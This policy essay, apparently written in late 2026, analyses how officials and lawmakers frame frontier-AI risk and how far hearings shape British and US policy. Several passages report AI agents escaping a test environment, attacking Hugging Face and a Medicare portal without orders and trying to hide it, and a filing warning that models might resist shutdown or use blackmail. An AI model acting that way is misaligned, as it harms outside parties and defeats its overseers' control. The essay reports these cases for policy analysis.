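Congress can also hold both private and public sessions on the same subject. In November Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, demanded a classified briefing on Nvidia for all members of Congress, according to PBS News' *'More questions than answers' about Nvidia’s Huang, Jeffries says in news conference* (2026). Lawmakers worried that Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy could have helped China obtain more powerful chips. They questioned him once in private and once in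 public in the first week of December, but AP reports that he did little to ease their concerns. Once the six companies have hired their auditors, a committee could likewise hold a private session on unrepaired weaknesses and a public one on whether each company had kept its promises.

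## How participants describe the risk and what policy each description favours

In December 2026, lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang about what China might have gained from American chips. Josh Hawley's hearing two months earlier was about who should pay when an AI agent does damage. These are two framings of the risk from the same industry. Framing means describing a problem so that some causes, and therefore some remedies, stand out. An accurate description can still leave a good deal out, so framing need not be dishonest.

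Similar comparisons can favour different policies. In 2023 Lindsey Graham compared powerful models to nuclear power stations and asked about a licence. This comparison favours allowing sales under a licence, because a licensed power station can sell electricity to anyone. In June 2026, less than three weeks after the US government had forced two models off the market, the director of the CIA compared powerful models to nuclear weapons, which nobody may sell. That comparison favours banning sales.

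| Description of the risk | Who has used it | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon in hostile hands | The heads of MI5 and the CIA | Controls on access and export, safeguards against misuse |
| A system that escapes control | Former employees, METR, Geoffrey Hinton | Containment, monitoring, outside evaluators, a power to stop |
| A defective product | Hawley, Chris Murphy, Paul Ohm | Liability for damage |
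| A secret to guard from China | Republican committee chairs, Jim Banks | Security rules for developers, penalties for copying |
| A threat to public trust | Liam Byrne's committee, Kanishka Narayan | Tests and reports that reassure customers |
| Conduct the law already covers | Google, Meta, IBM in 2023 | Enforcement by existing regulators |

Few people keep to one description. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used the first two in a single speech.

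### A weapon in hostile hands

Ken McCallum gave MI5's annual threat update on 13 October 2026, the day the AI companies appeared before Byrne's committee. Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats* reports him saying that AI was "already supercharging" the contest between hackers and defenders, and that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He took the misuse of AI for biological weapons most seriously, though he said it was "not yet realised". He worried that people with little skill could gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed, and that AI could generate new pathogens.

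That separation makes the warning more credible. But published accounts of the speech don't include the number of cases, and catching a terrorist who tried to use AI does not prove that the AI would have helped him.

Developers have supplied more detail on hacking. Anthropic cited the Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude in September 2025 in its October filing to sell shares to the public. The group tried to get into roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a limited number, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Hendrix (2026) read out recent headlines about Iran using an Anthropic model to target US warships and the Houthis using one to try to build ballistic missiles. The weapon description fits all these cases because people chose the target and used the model as a tool.

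McCallum's main new measure was an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying it would "separate the bluster from the realities". The Egyptian news site El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, drawing on Politico, adds that the centre should stop government departments from issuing conflicting assessments, and that ministers will decide how to respond. McCallum also wanted Britain to keep a "capability edge" over its enemies. That goal is hard to reconcile with slower AI development, because a security service that wants an edge needs early access to the strongest models.

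On 12 June the United States imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Two weeks later it let a restricted group of American partners use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with very limited access and agreed to let the government vet authorized partners one by one. Critics called this a de facto licensing scheme.

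Members of both parties, including Reps. Sam Liccardo and Jay Obernolte, asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to explain the decision. Their letter, published by Liccardo's office, asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" his department had used. They also wanted to know whether Anthropic's system could do anything that other AI tools could not, according to a news report on the office's website. Their questions exposed a weakness in the weapon description, which gives no test score above which a model counts as a weapon. Officials who rely on it can restrict one company's model and leave a similar one alone without having to explain the difference.

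### The comparison with nuclear weapons

On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said it was "not misplaced" to call the abilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was speaking at a Washington conference held by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS is a supplier to American intelligence agencies and announced a $1 billion credit programme for them at the conference.

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds in some respects. Only a few organizations can build a frontier model, and they need large numbers of advanced chips, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments can count and control both. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal the designs. An accident or attack can harm countries that had no say in how the owner guarded the technology.

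Stolen model weights differ from a stolen warhead in that the thief can make as many copies as he likes. He still needs chips to run them, but far fewer than the developer needed for training, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without the nuclear material.

AI models and nuclear weapons also differ in their uses. A model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, so restricting access takes a tool away from both. Nuclear deterrence also carries over poorly to AI, because it requires a country to know who attacked it. When Andy Burnham described the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to MPs, British investigators had not identified the attackers. The destructive power of nuclear weapons is known from Hiroshima and decades of tests, whereas estimates of what a model could do come mostly from exercises.

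Finally, a warhead in storage does nothing on its own, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. Ratcliffe's comparison is a good argument for guarding weights and tracking chips, but Graham's comparison to a power station is a better guide to accidents during testing.

### A system that escapes control

After discussing misuse, McCallum turned to this danger. He said that humans have never experienced "an actor which is smarter than we are", and that the problem deserved serious attention, "including in MI5". He had raised it a year earlier, before the summer's incidents. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reports that in October 2025 he called it "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, but said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

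The best evidence for this description is the behaviour of AI agents in 2026, which showed that agents can leave a test environment, attack outsiders and try to hide what they did. People who fear extinction also have to argue that later systems will resist every attempt to correct them, which this evidence does not establish. Their argument depends on how quickly capabilities grow and whether control methods keep up.

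Anthropic tells investors that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also says models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

People who think the danger begins inside the developer ask for containment and for evaluators with employee-like access, because rules that apply only on release would come too late. They can overlook deliberate misuse, since a model that always obeys its user is still dangerous when the user wants to attack a hospital.

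### Liability for a defective product

Hawley's rule that the maker should pay for harm does not depend on a forecast about extinction. It appeals to people who distrust both the companies and their predictions, and it relies on evidence courts are used to: a victim, a loss and missed warnings.

Some investors take a similar view. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question was how "model misbehavior" would affect the companies' ability to grow. Anthropic warned in its filing that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause.

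Liability works less well for the largest harms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi, reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. That would pay for any of the year's known break-ins many times over, but a pandemic can cost trillions. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrence beyond that point. Hawley's description is also of little use against a foreign spy who copies the weights, unless the law makes the developer pay for poor security.

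### China as a thief and as a supplier

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of a joint House investigation published a report on Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked.

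The chairs had two worries, one of which was copying. They found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The figures come from a competitor of the accused companies and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

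Distillation differs from stealing weights because the copier never has to enter the developer's servers. Guards, background checks and the reporting rules in Banks's bill could help protect the weights. To prevent distillation, a developer has to check who its customers are and notice suspicious patterns in their questions.

The chairs also worried about dependence on Chinese open-weight models, which American companies already use widely. Much of that use is hard to track. Because the Chinese developers publish the models themselves, there is no American secret to guard in this case. The recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use and penalising illicit extraction.

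Replacing Chinese open-weight models with American ones conflicts with the description of AI as a weapon. An American model good enough to do this would also be available to the terrorists McCallum worries about, and its developer could not withdraw it after release.

*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies. The experts have an obvious interest, but the chairs themselves found that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price customers wanted, which supports the warning about costs.

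Focusing on China also draws attention away from American developers' failures. An American company ran the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and no foreign government was involved in either case.

### Public trust and adoption

Byrne's committee argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, which makes safety an economic policy. Anthropic makes a similar argument to investors in its filing, quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warns that a serious incident at any developer could cause "public backlash" and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models did no harm. A company that is careful about safety therefore has a commercial reason to want rules for competitors that are not.

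The evidence that distrust holds back adoption is weaker than people who make this argument suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though the break-ins became public in the third. thezvi thought this was slow for the company and mainly blamed the relative quality of its models, not their safety. But this evidence covers only one company's paying customers, and a hospital or school might be more cautious.

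This description favours tests and reports that the public can see. It is less useful for a model that no customer uses, such as the most active one in the July attack. Companies can also gain trust through reassuring advertisements without making anything safer.

### Conduct that existing law covers

Google's Alice Friend told the New York City Council that using AI to do something illegal is still illegal. On this view, a new AI statute would mostly duplicate existing laws on hacking, fraud and negligence, and regulators who know their sectors should enforce those existing laws.

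Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave an example of the enforcement problem at the September discussion that Hendrix moderated. She said rules to protect people living near a data centre in Memphis already existed, but the rush to build had cut the permit process short. More rules would have helped little if officials had ignored them too. Her example is about neighbours' health rather than hacking, but a law on frontier models could fail in the same way.

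Better enforcement would still leave gaps. For example, many hacking offences require proof of intent, and British regulators have no power to test a model before its release.

### The July attack under four descriptions

The Hugging Face attack could support at least four different laws, depending on which fact lawmakers treat as the main problem.

If the model is described as a weapon, what matters most is that it could break into a real company, and that an enemy who obtained the weights could order it to do so again. This description favours a law restricting who may hold such a model, by requiring vetted staff, secure sites and permission to transfer it abroad. An export control alone would not have helped in July, because OpenAI neither exported nor released the model. The wider law would have helped only if its rules on secure sites had also stopped the agents from getting out.

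Greg Casar and his colleagues described the attack as the work of a system that escaped, which makes the failure of isolation the main fact. In their August letter to Mike Johnson, they wrote that a model meant to be tested without the internet had used an unknown vulnerability to "reportedly escape its test environment" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). This description favours a law that would set containment standards for internal tests, require live monitoring and make developers report the first unauthorized connection. If a regulator had received a report of the first connection on 26 May and had the power to halt testing, it could have acted six weeks before the attack.

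A lawmaker who thinks of the model as a product would begin with the loss to Hugging Face. But product liability usually applies to things a company sells, and OpenAI never sold this model. The law would have to cover internal use, or treat tests of hacking agents like blasting with explosives, where American courts can make a company pay for damage even if it was careful. The loss would also be difficult to prove, since the agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI could argue that whoever left working credentials exposed shared the blame. The payment might be too small to change how a rich developer runs its tests.

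Existing law would treat the incident mainly as an unauthorized entry. A person who broke in deliberately would have committed a crime, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. A legislature could close this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence like the one Australia was considering. Someone who thinks the law is adequate would leave the matter to lawsuits like the one filed in California in September.

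Of the four, only the containment law would clearly have required someone to act in May. It would not compensate Hugging Face, so lawmakers who want both containment and compensation would need to add liability.

### What Anthropic told different audiences

Anthropic's statements to lawmakers, officials and investors in the autumn of 2026 differ more in emphasis than in fact.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | What Anthropic's representative or filing emphasized |
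|---|---|---|
| Early September | Officials at a G20 technology summit | Praise for President Trump's support for data centres |
| September | The general public | A slower pace; agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| 13 October | The Commons committee | Its deployed models were safe; hacking was the most immediate risk; rules should be mandatory |
| 26 October | Investors | AI could pose existential risks; its safeguards might prove inadequate |

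Anthropic was more cautious in a filing published 13 days after Liam Booth-Smith gave MPs his assurance. It told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. The two statements are compatible, since a company can judge a model safe and admit that it may be wrong, but MPs would have found the warning to investors useful. A draft that already mentioned existential risks was circulating among investors by 30 September, so the company had thought about these warnings before Booth-Smith gave evidence.

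The law explains part of the difference. A company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list was still unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

The filing is harder to reconcile with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it will lose to rivals if it fails, and that it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. But Anthropic announced a unilateral six-week delay at the end of November, which was somewhat more cautious than this reading suggests.

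The comparison is weakest for defence audiences. Tom Brown spoke to officials who could help or hurt the company at the G20 summit, but the summit was not a defence forum. OpenAI provides a better example. Its representative told New York's council in October that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, while Caroline Zier warned a Hudson Institute conference in November about giving China too much information. Each addressed their audience's concern. The comparison lacks a prospectus because OpenAI filed its plans confidentially and Sam Altman signalled that it would not go ahead with a listing amid growing safety concerns.

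### Whether warnings of catastrophe help the leading companies

Sceptics such as Andrew Ng think that talk of catastrophe protects the leading companies. If lawmakers come to see AI models as weapons, they may restrict who can publish a model. Companies that run models on their own servers could keep operating under such restrictions by screening their customers, which is impossible for a company that publishes its weights once people have downloaded them.

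An open letter of July 2026 gives this argument some support. In it, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and many smaller companies urged the US government to avoid broad restrictions on open models. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had not signed. OpenAI's later signing, reported by TechRadar, weakens the pattern. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

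Anthropic also uses the dangers of AI to appeal to investors. According to Boston 25 News, it presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* read the filing as suggesting that Anthropic was best placed to deal with those risks.

But the prospectus is some evidence that the warnings are not mainly sales talk, since a company that used them to sell itself would be unlikely to tone them down there. According to thezvi, the prospectus does tone them down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and making the company sound as normal as possible. However, he thinks the danger is real, so he would probably find most prospectuses too calm. Another reason to doubt the sales explanation is that being seen as dangerous can hurt a company, as the June export control hurt Anthropic.

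People without a stake in the leading companies, including McCallum and Hinton, give similar warnings. A security service may gain staff and money from a new threat, but it does not benefit from Anthropic's market share. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

Lawmakers can judge a proposed rule by whom it would burden, without determining anyone's motives. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would remove competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, so lawmakers would need strong evidence that those models are dangerous. A requirement to report break-ins by AI agents would cost small developers little and would cost the most for companies that run thousands of agents at once.

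## Whether hearings and forums change policy

Liam Byrne believed his committee's report had influenced the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Introducing a transcript of Burnham's evidence of 30 November, Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee had already set out many of the principles "the PM picked up today". The timing fits his claim, since Burnham spoke twelve days after the report appeared, but governments often act after a hearing for reasons unconnected with it. Political scientists have counted how often committees get what they ask for and have developed ways to check claims like Byrne's.

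### What governments do with recommendations

For *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven House of Commons select committees over the years 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary, they estimated that all select committees together produced almost 1,500 reports in that period, with almost 40,000 recommendations and conclusions, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government.

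The government accepted around 40% of committee recommendations, and a similar share were later put into practice. This was more than many people in Westminster had assumed. However, about 40% of the recommendations asked for only a small change or no change to existing policy, and only about 20% concerned flagship policies. Around a third of the recommendations for significant change succeeded, so committees can raise their success rate by asking for smaller changes.

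Byrne's AI Safety and Security Bill, which would create a new regulator that could ban a model, would be a significant change. One in three is a reasonable but rough starting estimate of its chances, because the study covered many kinds of policy and Labour governed with a majority throughout the study period.

A government can also accept a recommendation and then do little about it, so counting only acceptances can overstate a committee's influence. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* describes how ministers agreed with an earlier Commons committee that Britain needed a law on AI. They promised to consult on rules for the most powerful models and to give the AI Safety Institute, now AISI, a basis in statute. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was still telling MPs that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. The government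 had not introduced such a bill by early December 2026.

Ministers sometimes respond late to committee reports. They had two months to respond to the September report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and had not done so three days after the deadline.

Committees also have influence that such counts miss. Benton told the Nuffield Foundation that a committee can change the outcome of a debate, as the Health Committee did over smoking in 2005. The government had planned to exempt some pubs and private clubs from its smoking ban, but the committee argued for a full ban, and MPs voted for one a few months later. Russell and Benton also described how fear of having to defend a decision in front of MPs makes officials more careful. This effect is hard to measure because the bad decisions are never made.

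Publicity is weak evidence that a hearing changed policy. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* looked at the 2010–15 Parliament, when several committees became much better known, and found it less clear that their impact on government had grown. Byrne's hearing was reported as far away as Argentina and Poland, but we can infer little from that coverage about how British ministers responded.

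### Who gets to inform Congress

Research on the US Congress has focused on who testifies. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, about ten per hearing. It compares which kinds of witness committees invited and how much analytical information each kind provided.

In *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, Mclaren identifies partisan incentives as the most important of many influences on whom members listen to. In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what legislators learn.

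This helps explain the American response to the July attack. Greg Casar could only ask for a hearing, while Josh Hawley could call one because he chaired a panel, so what Congress heard depended partly on which members held chairs.

The data stop in 2018, five years before Sam Altman first testified, so they include no hearings on what are now called frontier models. They also cover only what goes into Congress, so a researcher still has to trace a bill's progress to find out whether a witness changed the law.

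### Four kinds of effect

People who disagree about whether a hearing "worked" often have different effects in mind.

| Effect | What would count as evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Lawmakers or officials take up a subject they had neglected | After Chuck Schumer's forums, the senators' roadmap asked committees to define AGI and assess its dangers |
| Putting facts on the record | A witness discloses or confirms something that others can cite | Jason Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email |
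| Drawing commitments | A company or minister makes a promise in front of lawmakers | Anthropic told MPs it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger |
| Changing a legal text | A bill or rule changes to reflect what participants said | Illinois legislators defined who may audit a developer after requests from Anthropic and others |

Facts on the record are the easiest to attribute to a hearing because the transcript shows the witness giving them. Commitments are slightly harder to attribute, since a company may have already decided to make one and waited for a suitable audience. Legal changes affect companies most directly, but they are hard to attribute to a hearing because many people have usually worked on the text before it passes, often in private.

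One effect need not lead to another, as the fate of Altman's licensing proposal showed.

### Influence and capture

Lawmakers depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have interests of their own. It cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

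Whether a company's influence on policy counts as capture depends on the definition. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó defines capture broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, Anthropic's request to Illinois for a clearer rule on auditors counts as capture. Kevin Wei and colleagues define it more narrowly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), as an industry bending regulation to serve private interests over the public's. Under their definition, self-interested advice that improves a law need not be capture.

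Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that reaches policymakers. The experts worried mainly about capture that would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

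Seventeen interviews can show which routes of influence informed people consider important, but not how often companies succeed. The results still suggest that public testimony is only a small part of how companies influence policy. A company that can persuade lawmakers beforehand that the main question is competition with China has less to fear from a difficult hearing.

Byrne gave the Prime Minister an example that may count as information management. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real security secrets, but an MP who cannot read the redacted passages cannot tell which ones do.

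Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use "AI safety" to resist regulatory oversight. A simple version of that argument does not easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois, although those audits check companies against plans they write themselves.

### How to test a claim of influence

In process tracing, political scientists reconstruct the steps between a supposed cause and its effect and look for evidence at each step. Four checks are useful when applying this method to a hearing.

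Timing can rarely prove that a report changed policy, but it can rule this out if ministers had already made the decision. However, ministers may act before a report appears because they know what is coming, so the date of an inquiry's first letters matters as well as the date of publication.

Matching wording is stronger evidence of influence when the wording is unusual. By late 2026 nearly everyone in the debate favoured "transparency" and "independent" checks, so finding those words in two documents is weak evidence. A shared odd definition or specific deadline would be stronger, especially if it was missing from earlier drafts.

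Written comments on draft US regulations allow a stricter comparison, since researchers can read the draft, the comments and the final rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how such comments bring evidence to regulators, cites one such comparison, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Most forums can't be studied this way because they produce neither a draft nor a transcript.

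Participants' accounts are useful because only participants know what they read and whom they consulted. But committee chairs like to claim credit, and ministers like to appear to have acted on their own judgement, so an account is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest.

Finally, the researcher has to check for other causes. An attack, a leaked document or a call from a chief executive may explain the decision equally well, so the researcher has to ask what the government would probably have done if the committee had never met.

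### The Commons report and the Prime Minister's plans

Burnham's announcements of 30 November had several parts, and they need separate treatment because they began at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, chair of another Commons committee, asks the AI minister whether voluntary commitments are still enough |
| 16 September | Byrne writes to the minister about AI regulation |
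| 22 September | Burnham announces his G20 plan at the United Nations; Byrne's committee publishes its invitations to the companies |
| 13 October | The committee questions the companies and officials |
| 18 November | The committee publishes its report |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis |
| 29 November | AISI's letter reaches Burnham |
| 30 November | Burnham presents four principles to the Liaison Committee |

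The report cannot have produced the G20 plan, because Burnham told the United Nations three weeks before the hearing that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that he linked the plan to a meeting King Charles had convened the week before, and that he took the idea of small working groups from the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis.

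Burnham presented his four principles after the committee's report, so the report could have influenced them. Their wording is some evidence that it did. He asked for "independent verification", the phrase the committee had used for one of its ten gaps, and for developers to report incidents rapidly. But he had already called for transparency and access in September, and Onwurah had asked about incident reporting before Byrne's inquiry into AI security began.

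Burnham also said that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". The committee's summary of its report does not mention this, but Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in September and an Australian committee had recommended them in October. In his second essay on pacing AI, published in November, Amodei also called for independent evaluators, testing and auditing, according to IBTimes UK. The principles could have come from one or more of these sources.

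Burnham's omissions are more informative. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which summarizes his plans, does not mention the committee's most distinctive proposals, an AI bill and a regulator that could stop a model. The government instead asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

Downing Street promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. Like Australia's existing rule, the bill would place this duty on the victims of attacks rather than on developers.

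When Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report, Burnham said his intervention came from talks with the leading developers, including Anthropic, from AISI, and from conversations with other leaders. He did not credit the committee in that answer, although he could easily have thanked its chair. He may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to recommendations he had not adopted, but the omission still counts against Byrne's claim.

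The letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), the most obvious rival cause, probably did not lead to the policies Burnham announced. He received it only the day before, and ministers are unlikely to have designed four principles, a new Cabinet committee and a programme of international standards overnight. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" and that conversations had been going on as part of his G20 preparations. The institute probably advised him earlier in other ways, and the letter, whose main warning he read aloud, then gave him a public reason for the announcement.

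The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions better explains the domestic measures. Downing Street directly linked it to an urgent investigation and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. According to the Financial Times, cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Ough may be right about Burnham's tone, but the G20 announcement two months earlier shows he had begun to act before either event.

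On this evidence, Byrne's report may have reinforced two of the principles, but Burnham would probably have announced something similar without it. The government's position on legislation did not visibly change. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and ten weeks later ministers still had not chosen one.

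The Liaison Committee hearing is more likely to have influenced policy than the report. Burnham said it felt right to begin his "new conversation" about AI in front of that committee. His office published AISI's letter online the same afternoon and a two-page follow-up, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, that evening. He might have given a speech elsewhere instead, but the committee could ask him where the principles came from, and an audience at a speech could not.

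The formal response due in January 2027 will be a better test of the report's influence. If ministers propose a regulator with power to pause training, that will be stronger evidence of influence than a transparency measure, because the idea is much more distinctive. Australia's example could also explain such a decision, since it announced plans for its own frontier AI regulator on 10 November, the day Byrne's committee approved its report.

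### Officials who go to work for developers

Burnham said he had listened to Anthropic, which by then employed several people who knew Downing Street well. One of them, Liam Booth-Smith, had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff and gave evidence to Byrne's committee. Sunak, whose government set up AISI, sought official advice in 2025 on a paid post as senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). ACOBA was the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, under rules that normally bar them from lobbying the government for two years after leaving office.

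Matt Clifford's appointment at Anthropic caused more trouble. He had written the government's AI action plan and advised the Prime Minister on AI until 2025. The Stack reported that he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs in early September 2026, responsible for its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

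Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from ARIA reaching Anthropic. She also asked when a conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, which means leaving the room or handing over a decision when one's own interests are involved.

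Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* that Anthropic had said there would be no conflict. Clifford nevertheless announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September. He said he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

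A committee chair's influence is easier to believe in this case. Clifford gave up the post three days after a letter objecting to his keeping it, and the letter's demand was narrow enough for one person to meet. His own account does not mention Onwurah, and he was also facing criticism in the press, but much of that criticism came from her. She applied this pressure without holding a hearing.

Onwurah did not get everything she wanted. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the government asked Clifford to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while it looked for a successor, so he worked for both ARIA and Anthropic for about two months. Onwurah still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments. On the day Clifford resigned, Byrne's committee wrote to the business secretary about the government's reported decision to let him keep both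 roles in the first place (House of Commons, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

Such moves raise concerns about influence as well as leaked secrets. A former adviser knows which official will draft a bill and which arguments persuade a particular minister. Officials who hope for a job at a developer may also treat it gently while still in government, without anyone asking them to. A small charity that wants stricter rules usually cannot hire a former Downing Street chief of staff to make its case.

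The main reply is that few people understand both frontier AI and government. Many of them would refuse a public job that ruled out later work in the industry, and AISI already struggles to match developers' pay. Movement between government and industry can also benefit lawmakers. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist, and he then appeared before Byrne's committee among the industry's critics. Broadband Breakfast reports that Caroline Zier brought more than 15 years of defence policy experience to OpenAI. This presumably helps the company understand what the Pentagon needs.

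This reply works well for engineers who join AISI. It is less convincing for people a company hires to deal with governments, because much of what they offer is knowledge of government and the people in it. It also does not justify holding both jobs at once, because Britain could have had Clifford's expertise at ARIA and Anthropic could have hired him after he left.

A waiting period and a published record of meetings would deal with part of the problem while still letting people move between the two careers. They would also make claims of influence easier to test. Burnham named Anthropic among his sources, but if a former colleague had suggested one of his principles in a private conversation, no transcript would show it. His principles also don't look like a simple copy of what the company wanted, since Amodei's essay proposed principles for legislation and Burnham announced no law on frontier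 models.
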